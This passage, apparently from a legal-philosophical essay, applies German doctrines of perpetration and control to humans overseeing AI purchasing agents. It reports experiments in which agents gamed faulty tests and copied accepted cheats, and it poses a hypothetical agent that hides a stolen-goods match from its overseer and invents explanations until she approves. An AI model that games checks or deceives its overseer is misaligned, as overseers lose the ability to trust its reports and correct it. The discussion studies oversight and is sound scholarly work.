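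If the five agents are copies that always refuse together, the order fails with probability 0.2, and adding more copies would not change this.

Real copies will probably fall between these extremes. They run the same model, but chance plays a part in what a model produces, and each copy may have different material in front of it. Suppose that in a tenth of cases something in the order leads all five to the same response, with a 0.2 probability of refusal, and that in the remaining cases they respond independently. The probability that all five refuse is then

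0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.0203.

Even this modest connection makes complete refusal more than sixty times as likely as it would be among independent people.

Spare copies still help with accidents that affect only one of them, such as a lost connection or a badly loaded web page. They add little to readiness when the model itself refuses, because all the copies share the same disposition. The overseer's control then depends mostly on that disposition, and readiness depends largely on how the developer trained the model.

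The connection between agents can also be an advantage, because it can preserve the effect of a refusal. Among five independent people, at least one will almost certainly be willing to carry out an order for stolen valves, so one person's refusal does little to limit the desk perpetrator's power. If the whole fleet runs on a model that reliably recognizes and refuses such orders, every agent will refuse. This gives the overseer less control over that purchase, which most people would welcome.

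The same calculation applies to errors. If five independent checkers each overlook a forged delivery note with probability 0.2, all five will miss it one time in 3,125, but five copies with the same blind spot will all miss it one time in five. The overseer may mistake the copies' five approvals for five separate opinions, although they contain little more information than one.

The company could use models from several developers to make refusals and errors less correlated. But using different developers does not guarantee independence, since they may train their models on similar material. To measure this, the company would have to give all the models the same difficult orders and forged documents and count how often they fail together.

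### Who commands the fleet

The calculation so far assumes that the copies do not influence each other. Vaid (2026) tested this assumption with 20,111 agents in the 17 experiments of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code could not pass it. They could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, which Vaid counts as cheating.

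When they worked alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated, even though the record was empty. A further experiment showed that most of this increase came from one sentence telling the teams that passing the tests they could see was enough for acceptance. Of the single agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it.

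These first-round results also show that agents running the same model do not always act alike, although some of the variation may come from differences between the problems.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection beside it.

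Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was only 12%.

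Roxin's first source of heightened readiness was members' tendency to adapt to their group. Vaid's agents also behaved very differently in a group than alone, but the change worked against the person who gave the orders. At the East German border, the hierarchy that gave the order to shoot also gave the praise, which reinforced the order. In Vaid's experiments, the instructions prohibited cheating but the automatic test rewarded it, and many agents cheated.

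A company could create this conflict without noticing. Suppose its rules require three genuine offers for every purchase, but its software checks only that three documents are attached. One copy attaches an invented offer, and the shared record marks the purchase as accepted. If the other copies responded like most of Vaid's agents, the practice would spread even though the overseer had forbidden it. She would still have authority over the copies, but the software's check would have more influence on what they do.

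Vaid's results do not show how likely this is in purchasing. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Other agents' code may also have spread because it supplied a working method, whether or not it signalled permission. The model also made a great difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A company can therefore measure an overseer's power of command over a fleet for the particular model and the way its copies share their work.

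The experiments also suggest how she could strengthen it. When one cheater was present and nobody gave a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted in the record, so they have to come early. Switching to a fresh agent also helped. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

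These measures change what the copies see and how long they keep it. To this extent, García Alfaraz is right to draw attention to the structure. An overseer who cannot follow each purchase can still influence all of them through the shared record, the acceptance rule and the choice of model. But she controls a particular purchase this way only if those arrangements reliably determine whether and how it happens.

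How the company divides work within the fleet may also matter. If several copies share responsibility for checking a purchase, each might leave the checking to the others. The overseer could then command the fleet less effectively by addressing an order to all the copies than by assigning the task to one identifiable agent.

Even clear assignments may fail if the agents can communicate through a channel nobody planned. An overseer who controls only the official instructions does not control what agents learn from each other through that channel. To close it, she usually needs help from the people who run the servers and set access rights.

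## Control shared among developers, deployers and users

The people who run an agent's servers often work for a different company from the person who supervises it. A developer trains the model, which shapes how the agent tends to behave, a deployer gives the agent permissions, such as access to a bank account, and a user sets its task. In the purchasing example, the developer is an AI company, the deployer is the company that needs the valves, and the user is the overseer. When several people bring about one act together, German lawyers ask whether they had functional control.

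### A common plan and an essential contribution

Suppose two people rob a shop. One holds the cashier at gunpoint while the other empties the till. Robbery requires both a threat and a theft, so neither commits the full offence alone, but either could ruin the plan by walking out. They share control over what happens, and under § 25(2) of the Criminal Code both are perpetrators of the whole robbery.

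The Federal Court of Justice also looks at what each participant wanted. Under the court's standard formula, which Puppe (2013) quotes in *Die Architektur der Beteiligungsformen*, joint perpetrators want their own contribution to be part of a shared activity and see the others' conduct as completing their own part. A person who only wants to further somebody else's act is a helper.

Jurists disagree about whether a gang leader who plans a robbery but stays at home is a co-perpetrator. On the prevailing view, which Hefendehl (2023) sets out in *Vorlesung Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil*, a larger part in planning the crime can make up for a smaller part in carrying it out. The leader need not be at the scene or in contact with the others during the robbery. Opponents reply that a stricter rule would leave no gap in liability, because courts could convict the leader as an indirect perpetrator or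 at least as an instigator. The prevailing view is more useful for AI agents, since developers do their part long before the agent acts.

The International Criminal Court relied on functional control in its first verdict, in March 2012. Thomas Lubanga led an armed group in Ituri, eastern Congo, that recruited children under fifteen and used them in the fighting. The trial judges convicted him of committing these crimes jointly with others. The majority, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lubanga Decision Roundtable* (2012), required a common plan that would result in a crime if carried out, and an "essential contribution" to that plan by the accused.

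In the International Criminal Court's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012), the majority also required the accused to be aware that his contribution was essential. He must have meant the crime to happen, or been aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Awareness of a low risk was not enough. An earlier pre-trial decision in the case, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, required him to know that he could frustrate the plan by refusing to do his part.

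On appeal, Lubanga argued that only somebody who takes part personally and directly can commit a crime, and that his speeches in the training camps could have had only a negligible effect on recruitment. The International Criminal Court (2014) rejected the appeal, holding that an essential contribution can come at the planning stage, and that the test is control over the crime through that contribution and "the resulting power to frustrate its commission".

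The trial judges did not think he had to be involved in every military decision. Two witnesses said that he had opposed an attack on Ugandan troops in March 2003 but that his view had not prevailed, and the judges could not establish whether his staff had overruled or persuaded him. They still found his role essential because they considered all his activities together.

### Objections to the essential contribution

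One of the trial judges, Adrian Fulford, agreed with the conviction but not with this test. He thought that the words "jointly with another" in the Rome Statute required only an agreement and some contribution to the crime. Opinio Juris also argues that the majority misread the statute, and that no common law system is known to require an essential contribution. Fulford also noted that Roxin seems to have required only a contribution of "substantial importance", which would make the court's test stricter than the theory it came from.

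Van den Wyngaert shared Fulford's concern that the test makes judges speculate about whether the crime would have happened without the accused. This is a serious difficulty in a war crimes trial, because nobody can repeat the war with a different leader, but it is a smaller one for software. The company can give the purchasing agent an old order again, with payments blocked, and change one thing at a time, such as the model version or the wording of the task. It cannot repeat the human decisions this way, or find out whether another employee would have placed the same order.

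Her other objection, which is harder to answer, was that judges who ask how much a person contributed to a broadly defined plan may lose sight of that person's connection to the crime. She would instead require a direct contribution, meaning one with an immediate impact on how the elements of the crime come about. Under this test, buying the gun used in a killing would not count, even if the gun was essential. Planning can sometimes count, for example when a squadron carries out an air raid that nobody could fly without coordination.

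### A general, a data analyst and a software engineer

Coco applies the court's test to an autonomous weapon. A general deploys it in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. In the variation on joint control, a data analyst manipulates data to hide these errors, a software engineer overrides the safeguards, and the general authorizes the strike. Many civilians die. Coco considers all three joint perpetrators, because they collaborated intentionally and each made an essential contribution to a plan that was virtually certain to result in a crime.

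The example leaves out facts that determine whether each contribution is essential. The general already knows about the errors, so hiding them matters only if somebody else would otherwise have seen them and stopped the deployment. The engineer is essential only if no colleague would have overridden the safeguards instead. A person with functional control has power because the others cannot easily do without them, whereas a commander with organizational control benefits from having subordinates who are easy to replace.

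Now suppose the three never spoke to each other. The analyst hid the errors to protect a promotion, the engineer disabled the safeguards for a test and forgot to restore them, and the general trusted the clean data. The same civilians die, and the strike still depends on what each of them did. But they have no common plan, so they do not have joint control.

Real cases will more often resemble this second version. Coco notes that developers, officers and operators know different things and are involved to different degrees, and that some developers finish their part months or years before anybody uses the system. He identifies this as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an AI system that it is hard to identify one who is responsible for what it does. Vast and varied training sets make this worse, since they can influence a system in ways that no single person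 knows about or controls.

Some scholars would use another doctrine, the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, when an autonomous system departs from what its users planned. This doctrine makes the members of a criminal plan liable for a further crime that was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan. Coco is not persuaded, because the doctrine still requires somebody to commit the further crime, and a machine without legal personality cannot. The doctrine would not help define control either, because it extends liability to acts that the members did not decide on.

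### Blocking a purchase and directing it

The purchasing agent would not exist without the developer's model, could not pay without the company's permissions, and would have nothing to buy without the overseer's task. If an essential contribution were enough for control, all three would share control over every purchase.

The court's phrase "power to frustrate" describes a power to block, and a person can block a purchase without having any say in what the agent buys, from whom or on what terms. The bank could refuse the transfer and the electricity supplier could cut the power, but nobody would say that either controls the company's choice of valves.

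The robbers, too, can only block each other, but they have agreed on which shop to rob and how, and each of them keeps the plan going by not walking out. In functional control, then, the direction comes from the shared plan. When people who can each block an act have no shared plan, it is possible that none of them directs it.

Whether the developer, the company and the overseer have such a plan depends on how broadly we describe it. All three want the agent to buy industrial supplies for the company, and each could prevent that, so they control it together. But the developer has never heard of this week's order for valves, so only the overseer and whoever in the company authorized her budget share the plan for that order. The agent may still choose the supplier on grounds that nobody discussed, and no plan covers that choice.

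Van den Wyngaert's objection also applies in a commercial setting. If the plan is as broad as "buying supplies", every party to it controls everything the agent does. To avoid this, a definition of joint control should require the plan to cover the specific feature of the act at issue. An agreement among three parties to use a purchasing agent, for example, would not be enough to show that they jointly controlled its choice of supplier.

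### An update that nobody mentions

Suppose the agent has always ranked suppliers mainly by price. The developer then releases an update that gives more weight to fast delivery, without telling the company or the overseer. The next order is for 40 valves at no more than €9,500. One supplier offers them for €9,000 in nine days, and another for €9,200 in four. The old version would have chosen the first offer, but the new one chooses the second. The overseer sees the supplier's name, the price and the delivery date, finds nothing wrong, and lets the payment go through.

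| | What they could block | What they could direct | Knew of the new ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All purchases, by withdrawing the model | How the agent ranks suppliers in general | Yes |
| Company | All purchases, by withdrawing account access | Price ceilings, lists of permitted suppliers | No |
| Overseer | This purchase | Goods, quantity, deadline, price limit | No |

The overseer controlled the €9,200 payment to this supplier. She knew whom she was paying, for what and how much, and she could have stopped it. Her mistake concerned only her motive, so it would matter only if the company's rules required the cheapest suitable offer.

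Neither she nor the company controls the ranking. Both could have rejected the result, but neither knew that there was a new criterion. The developer chose the criterion and so directed the ranking in general, but this is not enough for control over this purchase by the standard of the Lubanga judgments, because the developer could not know that the purchase would follow.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) describe a similar shift in military targeting in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*. They argue that a system that filters possible targets before an officer sees them moves discretion from the battlefield to the designers who set its logic, thresholds and training data. Their main example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to recommend people as targets. They cite a press report in which a source said that the numbers kept changing because they depended on the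 threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

They are right that the person who sets the bar decides something important. But they go further and treat developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders, each in charge of a different layer of the system. That could help a court distribute responsibility, but it describes control accurately only if each person knows what their layer will do in use. In the purchasing example, the developer directed a ranking rule but did not command a purchase.

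The result would change if the developer told the company about the update and let the company refuse it. The company could run a few hundred old orders through the new version, with payments blocked, and compare the suppliers that version chose with the earlier ones. If the company then accepted the update, the preference for fast delivery would be part of a plan it shared with the developer, and either could end the arrangement. If the developer announced the update but did not let the company refuse it, the company would know about the change but would have no new power over the ranking unless it was willing to give up the agent.

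### The person who does nothing

Many of the people around an agent contribute by not intervening. Under § 13 of the German Criminal Code, someone who fails to prevent a harm can be liable as if they had caused it, but only if they had a legal duty to prevent it and were able to do so. Lawyers call a person with such a duty a guarantor. A parent who watches their child drown in a shallow pond can be guilty of homicide, while a stranger who does the same commits only the much less serious offence of failing to render assistance.

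Some guarantors must protect a particular person, as parents do, while others must guard against a particular source of danger, such as a dog or a machine. An overseer would normally be the second kind. Coco thinks users may be liable as perpetrators by omission if they realize that an AI system is leading to unlawful conduct, have a duty to stop it, and deliberately do not.

A duty to act does not give anyone more power to act. Suppose the overseer and a visitor are watching the same screen, and each can reach the stop button. Both see the agent start to pay a fraudster, and neither presses the button. Only the overseer had a duty to act, so only she is likely to be liable for the loss, although the visitor could have prevented it just as easily. This supports Roxin's distinction between a duty to act and control over the act.

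The overseer also differs from the visitor in that she gave the agent its task. If she sees the payment, understands it and has time to stop it, then by staying silent she decides something her instructions left open. It seems reasonable for a definition of control to treat this like an approval. Roxin's remarks on omissions do not rule this out, since the overseer's control would rest on her instructions and her silence together. If she has not noticed the payment, she has made no such decision.

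### Human control as a set of duties

Marta Bo (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, bases her account of meaningful human control on omissions. She expects that the human at fault will usually have failed to stop an unlawful attack, and that few people will use these weapons to commit a war crime on purpose. When an autonomous process comes between a human action and its result, it is hard to prove that the human foresaw and caused the result. It is easier to prove that somebody had a duty to stop the weapon, could have done so, and did not.

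The law of war already contains suitable duties. Those who plan or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Bo proposes a treaty that would oblige states to ensure meaningful human control and turn this obligation into legal duties for particular people. States would have to identify these people at each stage of an attack, taking into account how the military distributes decisions and how the weapon works. States would also have to enable these people to fulfil their duties.

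This last requirement keeps the duties from being used to find scapegoats. Bo quotes two scholars of the law of war, Sassoli and Quintin, who write that what counts is "the practical possibility to take precautions" and the necessary knowledge of the risks, rather than authority on paper. An officer who receives a warning two seconds before impact may have a duty to suspend the attack, but would not be liable for failing to do so.

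Bo's proposal depends on courts being able to punish omissions. Most national legal systems allow this, but the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. Bo cites the scholar Dörmann's view that someone who neglects the required precautions commits a war crime only if the neglect is evidence of an intent to attack civilians. An operator who carelessly let a weapon continue might therefore escape conviction at the International Criminal Court.

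Bo's account has a clear advantage over functional control in addressing the problem of many hands, because it does not require a common plan. Each person has their own duty, which a court can examine separately. The purchasing example is outside Bo's subject, but if her account were extended to it, an employee of the developer could have a duty to announce changes to the ranking. Someone at the company could have a duty to test each update and the authority to refuse it, and the overseer could have a duty to check payments. When the update arrived without notice, the developer's employee would have failed in their duty. The company's tester had no announced update to test, and the overseer could not have recognized a new ranking rule from a single order.

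But Bo starts from criminal responsibility and asks how much control a person needs before it is fair to punish them for not acting. A person can have that much control without deciding what the system does. Suppose the developer announces the preference for fast delivery, the tester finds the results on old orders acceptable, and the overseer checks the supplier's papers carefully. The system still buys stolen valves, because thieves can often deliver at once and the papers are good forgeries. All three people did their duties and had a real chance to stop the purchase, but none decided to buy stolen goods.

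## Whether control is a fact or a judgment about responsibility

None of the three people decided to buy stolen valves, yet on one reading of the responsibility principle the overseer controlled the purchase anyway. The argument for this has two premises:

1. A person behind has control over an act if the person in front is not fully responsible for it.
2. An AI agent is never responsible for anything it does.

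It follows that anyone who uses an agent controls it, whether they watch it closely or not at all, so the test cannot distinguish good supervision from bad.

The proposal avoids this result by giving the imagined buyer the agent's information and options but not its immunity from punishment. A critic can call this an evasion, because lack of responsibility is one of the main differences between an agent and a human buyer, and leaving it out may mean describing an employee who does not exist. The proposal therefore needs a better reason for leaving it out than avoiding an unwelcome result.

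### The uncle and the nephew

One reason is that the argument reverses the responsibility principle. Under that principle, the person behind normally has no control if the person in front is fully responsible. It does not follow that the person behind has control whenever the person in front is not responsible.

Many German scholars nevertheless accept the reversed principle, at least for children. Some derive control from the adult's legal superiority, and Herzberg speaks of control through responsibility. Roxin held that an adult who gets a child under fourteen to commit a crime is an indirect perpetrator in every case. In *Zur Abgrenzung der mittelbaren Täterschaft von der (versuchten) Anstiftung*, Sinn (2024) reads Roxin as including children who in fact understand the wrong and could refuse. On these views, the argument about AI agents is hard to reject.

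The BGH (2023) rejected them in a case about an eleven-year-old boy. His mother had fled to a women's shelter with her children because she feared another sexual assault by her brother-in-law. While the boy was visiting his father, the brother-in-law told him to go back to the shelter, take a sharp knife from the kitchen and kill his mother in her sleep. He showed the boy a video of a stabbing and promised him sweets, a motorcycle and the return of some toys. He explained that the boy was too young to be punished, whereas he would go to prison if he did it himself. The boy pretended to agree and later told his mother.

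A court in Kiel convicted the uncle of attempted murder committed through the boy. The BGH changed this to attempted instigation, because the uncle would not have controlled the killing. The uncle had no doubt that the boy could see how wrong the killing was, and did nothing to hide this from him. He left the time and details to the boy, who was to act in a place the uncle did not know and could not influence.

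The judges also reasoned more generally that if the person behind an act controlled it whenever the person carrying it out lacked guilt, nobody could ever instigate someone who acts without guilt, although the statute allows for this. Lawmakers had dropped the requirement of guilt for the main offence in 1943, when courts already recognized indirect perpetration, and they would have had little reason to do so if the person behind were always a perpetrator in such cases. The judges also held that the power to steer depends only on the actual facts, and § 19 does not show a particular child's actual abilities because it applies to every child under fourteen.

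Sinn agrees and adds that § 19 governs the child's relationship to criminal law, not to the adult. Likewise, the fact that no court can convict an AI agent concerns the agent's relationship to criminal law, and we can't infer from it what the overseer did.

Bode (2024) calls the decision's reasoning a genuine novelty and criticizes it. Eisele (2024), in *Strafrecht AT*, supports the approach but thinks there is room to doubt whether an eleven-year-old fully understood what his uncle was asking. The judges expected adults to usually have control over children's crimes, because most children lack the necessary maturity.

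### The version of the test that survives

Eisele treats a deficit in the person in front as only an indication of control, and requires that the person behind also steer the act through superior knowledge or will. Eisele would consider how strongly the adult influenced the child, and whether the adult kept control over later events by giving instructions or checking on the child. This fits Koch's condition that the person behind must know the facts that give them control.

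If we apply these requirements to an AI agent, the test no longer covers everyone. Suppose the purchasing agent checks serial numbers against a register of stolen goods but does not notice when a seller leaves out a digit. An overseer who knows this tells a thief to shorten the numbers, and the agent buys his valves. She controls the purchase of stolen goods. If the thief leaves out the digit on his own and she knows nothing about it, she does not control whether the purchase is of stolen goods, though the thief might. The agent is incapable of responsibility in both cases.

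The surviving version of the test is therefore that *a human controls an agent's act if they know what the act depends on and use this knowledge to determine whether and how it happens.* Under this test, an overseer who reads the original documents and then approves or rejects the payment also has control. The agent has no responsibility, but this does not matter because the test does not depend on it.

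Responsibility is also a poor guide in the other direction, as organizational control illustrates. When the BGH decided the nephew's case, it referred to its earlier rulings on the Cat King and the Berlin Wall, in which it had found control behind people who were fully responsible. All four combinations are therefore possible:

| Person in front | Fully responsible? | Does the person behind have control? |
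|---|---|---|
| Nurse who thinks the poison is a painkiller | No | Yes |
| Nephew whom his uncle asks to kill | No | No |
| East German border guard | Yes | Yes |
| Buyer who accepts a bonus for buying stolen valves | Yes | No |

Some scholars reject the third combination to preserve the principle. According to Küpper, Welzel considered a perpetrator behind a fully liable perpetrator an *Unbegriff*, a contradiction in terms. Freie Universität Berlin's *Mittelbare Täterschaft Prüfungsschema* explains that those who still reject the idea argue that the rules on instigation deal adequately with the person behind. The majority allows exceptions to the principle where that person actually controls the one in front.

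The exception makes sense if responsibility matters because a responsible person may refuse, which usually makes the result uncertain. An apparatus like the one at the Berlin Wall removes much of this uncertainty. An AI agent is never responsible, but it may be as hard to predict as a responsible person. An evaluator should therefore measure the uncertainty directly, for example by running the same order many times with payments blocked.

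The drawback, Puppe argues, is that the line between a responsible perpetrator and a mere tool is blurred if one looks only at the facts, and lawyers need normative criteria to draw it sharply. In *Die Architektur der Beteiligungsformen*, which the BGH cited, she also complains that giving up the responsibility principle dissolves the boundary between instigation and indirect perpetration. A company that uses the surviving test has to accept degrees of control or set its own thresholds.

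### Jakobs's challenge

If the BGH is right, control is a fact about who steers the act. According to *Dominio del hecho y autoría mediata en aparatos organizados de poder* (Jiménez Martínez, 2015), Welzel went further and thought that the difference between perpetrators and participants existed in social life before any statute, and that lawmakers could not abolish it.

Jakobs takes a very different view in his lecture *El ocaso del dominio del hecho* ("The twilight of control over the act"). He argues that lawyers first have to settle who is responsible for a course of events, and should consider control only afterwards, when they compare how much each responsible person contributed.

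Jakobs begins with people who carry out an act themselves, because their control seems most obvious. A chemical plant worker's job is to empty a tank into a river under precisely defined conditions. When the conditions are met, he opens the valve, although he knows from overhearing two engineers that the tank contains waste that it is a crime to discharge. Jakobs holds that the engineers commit the offence and the worker does not, because the quality of the liquid is their business and he knows about it only by chance. If the worker is not responsible even though his hand is on the valve, he knows the facts and he could refuse, then these cannot be what makes a person responsible.

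Jakobs makes a similar argument about knowledge. An engineering student works as a labourer in the holidays, and a foreman tells him how to store some building materials. The student knows from his studies that this will ruin them, but he does as he is told. Jakobs thinks the law should treat him as ignorant, because a labourer's role does not include checking the foreman's instructions. The foreman is therefore responsible for the damage, although a court could not convict him of causing it intentionally. On this account, whether the person in front has a deficit depends on their role, not on what they know.

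In Jakobs's view, "control" adds nothing to the explanation of indirect perpetration. Lawyers first establish that the person behind a deceived or incapable person is responsible for what that person does, and then call this control. But where several responsible people work together, he accepts that they can have different amounts of control. Those who contribute early set a frame, and the person who acts last fills it in. He imagines a country's president pressing a button to open a fully automated factory. Nobody would call the president the main producer of what the factory makes, because others have already settled nearly everything. In the same way, a person who sets off a carefully prepared bomb might be only a helper.

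Jakobs gives little weight to the fact that the person at the button could refuse to press it, because an indispensable supplier could also prevent the crime, and so could a passer-by who calls the police. His argument supports the distinction between blocking a purchase and directing it.

According to Jiménez Martínez, critics often object that theories replacing control with normative attribution lead back to a model in which everyone involved is a perpetrator. Jakobs partly avoids this by excluding neutral contributions, such as that of a taxi driver, who has to drive safely but need not care what the passenger does on arrival. But among the remaining participants he sees only differences of degree, which he considers relevant mainly to sentencing.

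Jakobs's examples are stronger as arguments about responsibility than as arguments about control. Even if the chemical worker has no duty to protect the river, he knew what the tank contained and decided to open the valve. Jakobs can say that this does not matter for punishment, but it remains true. Jakobs himself describes control as merely factual, which is why he thinks it cannot justify a duty. Someone defining control can accept that conclusion, but can then no longer claim that control by itself establishes who deserves blame.

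The proposal can also use his distinction between frame and filling. In the purchasing example, the overseer's frame consists of 40 valves, a deadline and a price limit. The agent fills it in by choosing a supplier and bargaining. An auditor can record which features of the purchase were settled by the overseer and which by the agent without deciding who is responsible for them.

### When the reasoning becomes circular

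If lawyers infer control from responsibility, they cannot then use control to explain responsibility. Suppose the company's job description makes the overseer "responsible for every payment", and one of the 400 payments she approves in a shift goes to a fraudster. Her manager says she must answer for the loss because she controlled the payment, and he cites the job description as evidence that she controlled it. But the job description would be the same if her screen had been blank all day, so it does not show that she controlled the payment.

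The manager's reasoning resembles Jakobs's reasoning about the student. If a role can be grounds to disregard knowledge someone has, a company might also use a role to credit someone with knowledge they lack. Jakobs does not draw this conclusion, and his theory concerns what people may fairly expect of each other, not what employers choose to write down. But this possibility shows why a definition of control has to depend on what the overseer actually knew and could do.

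The German doctrine uses both factual criteria and judgments about responsibility. Whether the nurse knew what was in the syringe is a question of fact. How serious a threat must be to make the person behind it a perpetrator is a legal threshold, which most scholars take from § 35. The BGH's decision on the nephew is also partly evaluative, because the judges want courts to evaluate the events as a whole, so Sinn calls their approach "factual-evaluative".

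Eisele suggests that the court may not have wanted to treat every such adult as an indirect perpetrator because the uncle would then have escaped punishment for the murder plan. He had not yet come close enough to the killing for an attempt, whereas an attempt to instigate a murder is punishable much earlier. If so, the wish to punish the uncle helped determine whether he had control. The court's other reasons do not depend on this possibility.

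A test of control unavoidably involves some value judgments, but they need not make it circular. Although lawmakers weigh risks and freedoms when they set an alcohol limit for drivers, whether a particular driver has exceeded it is a fact. A company can likewise decide in advance which facts an overseer has to know and how reliably the agent has to follow her corrections. An auditor can then check whether a particular purchase met these standards. The test is circular only if the auditor has to know who deserves blame before applying the standards.

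Roxin answered the demand for a definition with his open concept, in which groups of typical cases describe who the "central figure" is. Jakobs points out that Roxin needs the broad idea of a central figure because some perpetrators have no control. For example, parents who manage their child's savings are perpetrators of a breach of trust whether they take the money, encourage a friend to take it, or watch the friend take it, because they have a special duty to the child. Jakobs asks how a single concept of the perpetrator can consist of control in some offences and duty in others.

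One could therefore object that "central figure" is empty without the groups of cases. Being told to look for the central figure doesn't help someone decide whether the developer or the overseer controlled a purchase. Roxin can reply that the phrase is only a guide for lawyers and that the groups supply the content. According to Jakobs, Roxin's method is to follow the subject closely through all its different forms instead of deriving the results from one principle.

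This is a reasonable answer for lawyers, who can compare a new case with many old ones. It is less helpful for AI agents, because there is no agreed list of cases in which a human clearly did or did not control one. An evaluator can still use the groups to decide what to look for, such as a hidden fact, pressure that the other party cannot resist, or an organization that reliably carries out orders. But an evaluator who also adopts the lawyers' conclusions adopts their judgments about punishment too.

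### Control without intent

A further problem is that the doctrine covers only intentional offences. One common definition, which Jakobs quotes from the jurist Reinhart Maurach, describes control as intentionally having the course of events in one's hands. But the company in the purchasing example does not want stolen goods, and most of the harm that agents do is probably unintended too.

The criteria can apply without criminal intent, since an overseer can also steer a lawful purchase towards her own purpose.

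The case is harder when she intends the purchase but not the harm. Control requires knowledge of the harmful feature, so under the criteria, nobody controlled that feature in most accidents. Lawyers looking for a liable person will find this conclusion unsatisfactory, but it is often true. It can also be useful before any harm happens, since a company can check a purchase for features that nobody controls.

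Some people know about a risk but not about a particular harm. Jakobs describes a seller who advertises a substance as completely harmless while accepting that it might not be. He asks what this seller controls, since the harm depends on what unknown buyers choose to do with the substance. The seller is still responsible for the harm, which Jakobs takes as evidence that responsibility does not rest on control.

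The same can happen with the purchasing agent, which handles missing digits poorly. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 purchases a month, and tests suggest that three of them will involve stolen goods. Checking the serial numbers manually would reduce this to one. If the overseer knows these figures and decides against the check, she roughly controls the rate at which the company buys stolen goods, but not any individual purchase, because she doesn't determine when it happens or who the seller is. A court might still find that she acted intentionally, because German law can treat a person who accepts a foreseen harm as intending it.

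To cover careless overseers too, a company might ask what the overseer should have known instead of what she knew. This would bring back the circularity, because what she should have known depends on her duties. Jakobs avoids this problem because he starts from responsibility and applies the same reasoning to careless and intentional conduct. In his view, a gun owner who thoughtlessly leaves a weapon unlocked can take part in a killing he never considered.

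Gründel would also make indirect perpetration part of the general rules on attribution, which apply to negligence too. He asks whether a harm is attributable to what the first person did, without treating the second person's act as the first person's own. In one of his examples, somebody shoots a man who is breathing, and the movement of the man's chest slightly changes where the bullet enters. Gründel thinks it would be absurd to say that the gunman used the victim as an instrument against himself, since it is enough that the gunman caused the wound.

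That approach may well be simpler for courts, but a company that used it would not know who decided what its agent did. If an overseer skips a check and the company records the resulting purchase of stolen valves as one she controlled, it may discipline her and never find out that its agent overlooks missing digits.

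## Deceived humans as instruments of an AI

An agent that overlooks a missing digit in a serial number is as badly informed as the overseer who relies on it. But its records might instead contain the full number and a match in the register of stolen goods, while it reports to her that the check found nothing. If she then releases the payment, she is a deceived instrument like the nurse with the syringe, except that an AI agent rather than a person has deceived her.

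German jurists developed their criteria for a person behind the act who can stand trial. If we apply these criteria to an AI, we can at most find out what determined the human's act, but it is harder to find someone who can be held responsible for it.

### What knowledge-domination would require of an AI

An AI would have to meet three conditions:

1. It has information about the act that the human lacks.
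2. The human acts on a false belief that the AI has caused, or that it has detected and uses.
3. The AI steers the outcome through that belief.

The AI doesn't have to be the source of the human's false belief. Six weeks after its decision on the nephew, the BGH (2023) upheld the conviction of a man who had driven his dependent partner to attempt suicide. It held that the person behind the act doesn't have to cause the other person's defect, as long as he recognizes and uses it.

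Steering someone takes more than causing them to make a mistake. A wrong timetable makes people miss their trains, but it doesn't steer them, because it doesn't change in response to what they do. The doctor, by contrast, would presumably have invented another story if the nurse had asked why the painkiller looked cloudy.

In criminal law, the person behind must also act intentionally, and it is disputed whether an AI can intend anything. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose to get round this by using observable features of an AI system as stand-ins for mental states: its pursuit of a goal for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety measures for reasonable care. They do not want to make the AI a legal person. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI sets up further agents that copy large amounts of protected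 material. Mukherjee and Chang would map how the people and systems influenced each other, and divide the blame among developers, deployers and users on that basis.

Only the AI's pursuit of a goal and its predictions matter for a finding of control. Poor safety measures may suggest that the developer was careless, but they are not evidence that the AI controlled anyone.

An evaluator can look for steering by repeating the stolen purchase with payments blocked and changing one fact at a time. If the agent reports that the check found no match whether or not the register contains one, the report is probably a stock phrase. If it reports the match to an overseer who has already seen the register but conceals it from one who has not, the report depends on what the overseer believes. If it answers each of her doubts with a new false explanation until she approves, her approval is hard to explain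 as an accident. The evaluator can establish this without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

Such tests also exclude plain errors. Language models sometimes invent facts, and an agent that invents a delivery date has no better information than the overseer. Both are wrong about the date, and neither controls the consequences.

The overseer's decision was not fully hers if it depended on a falsehood that varied with what she believed. This holds even if, as a sceptic may argue, an agent could pass all of these tests by reproducing patterns from human lies, with no aim of its own. That lack of an aim would be a good reason not to blame the agent.

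### A worker who sees one piece of the plan

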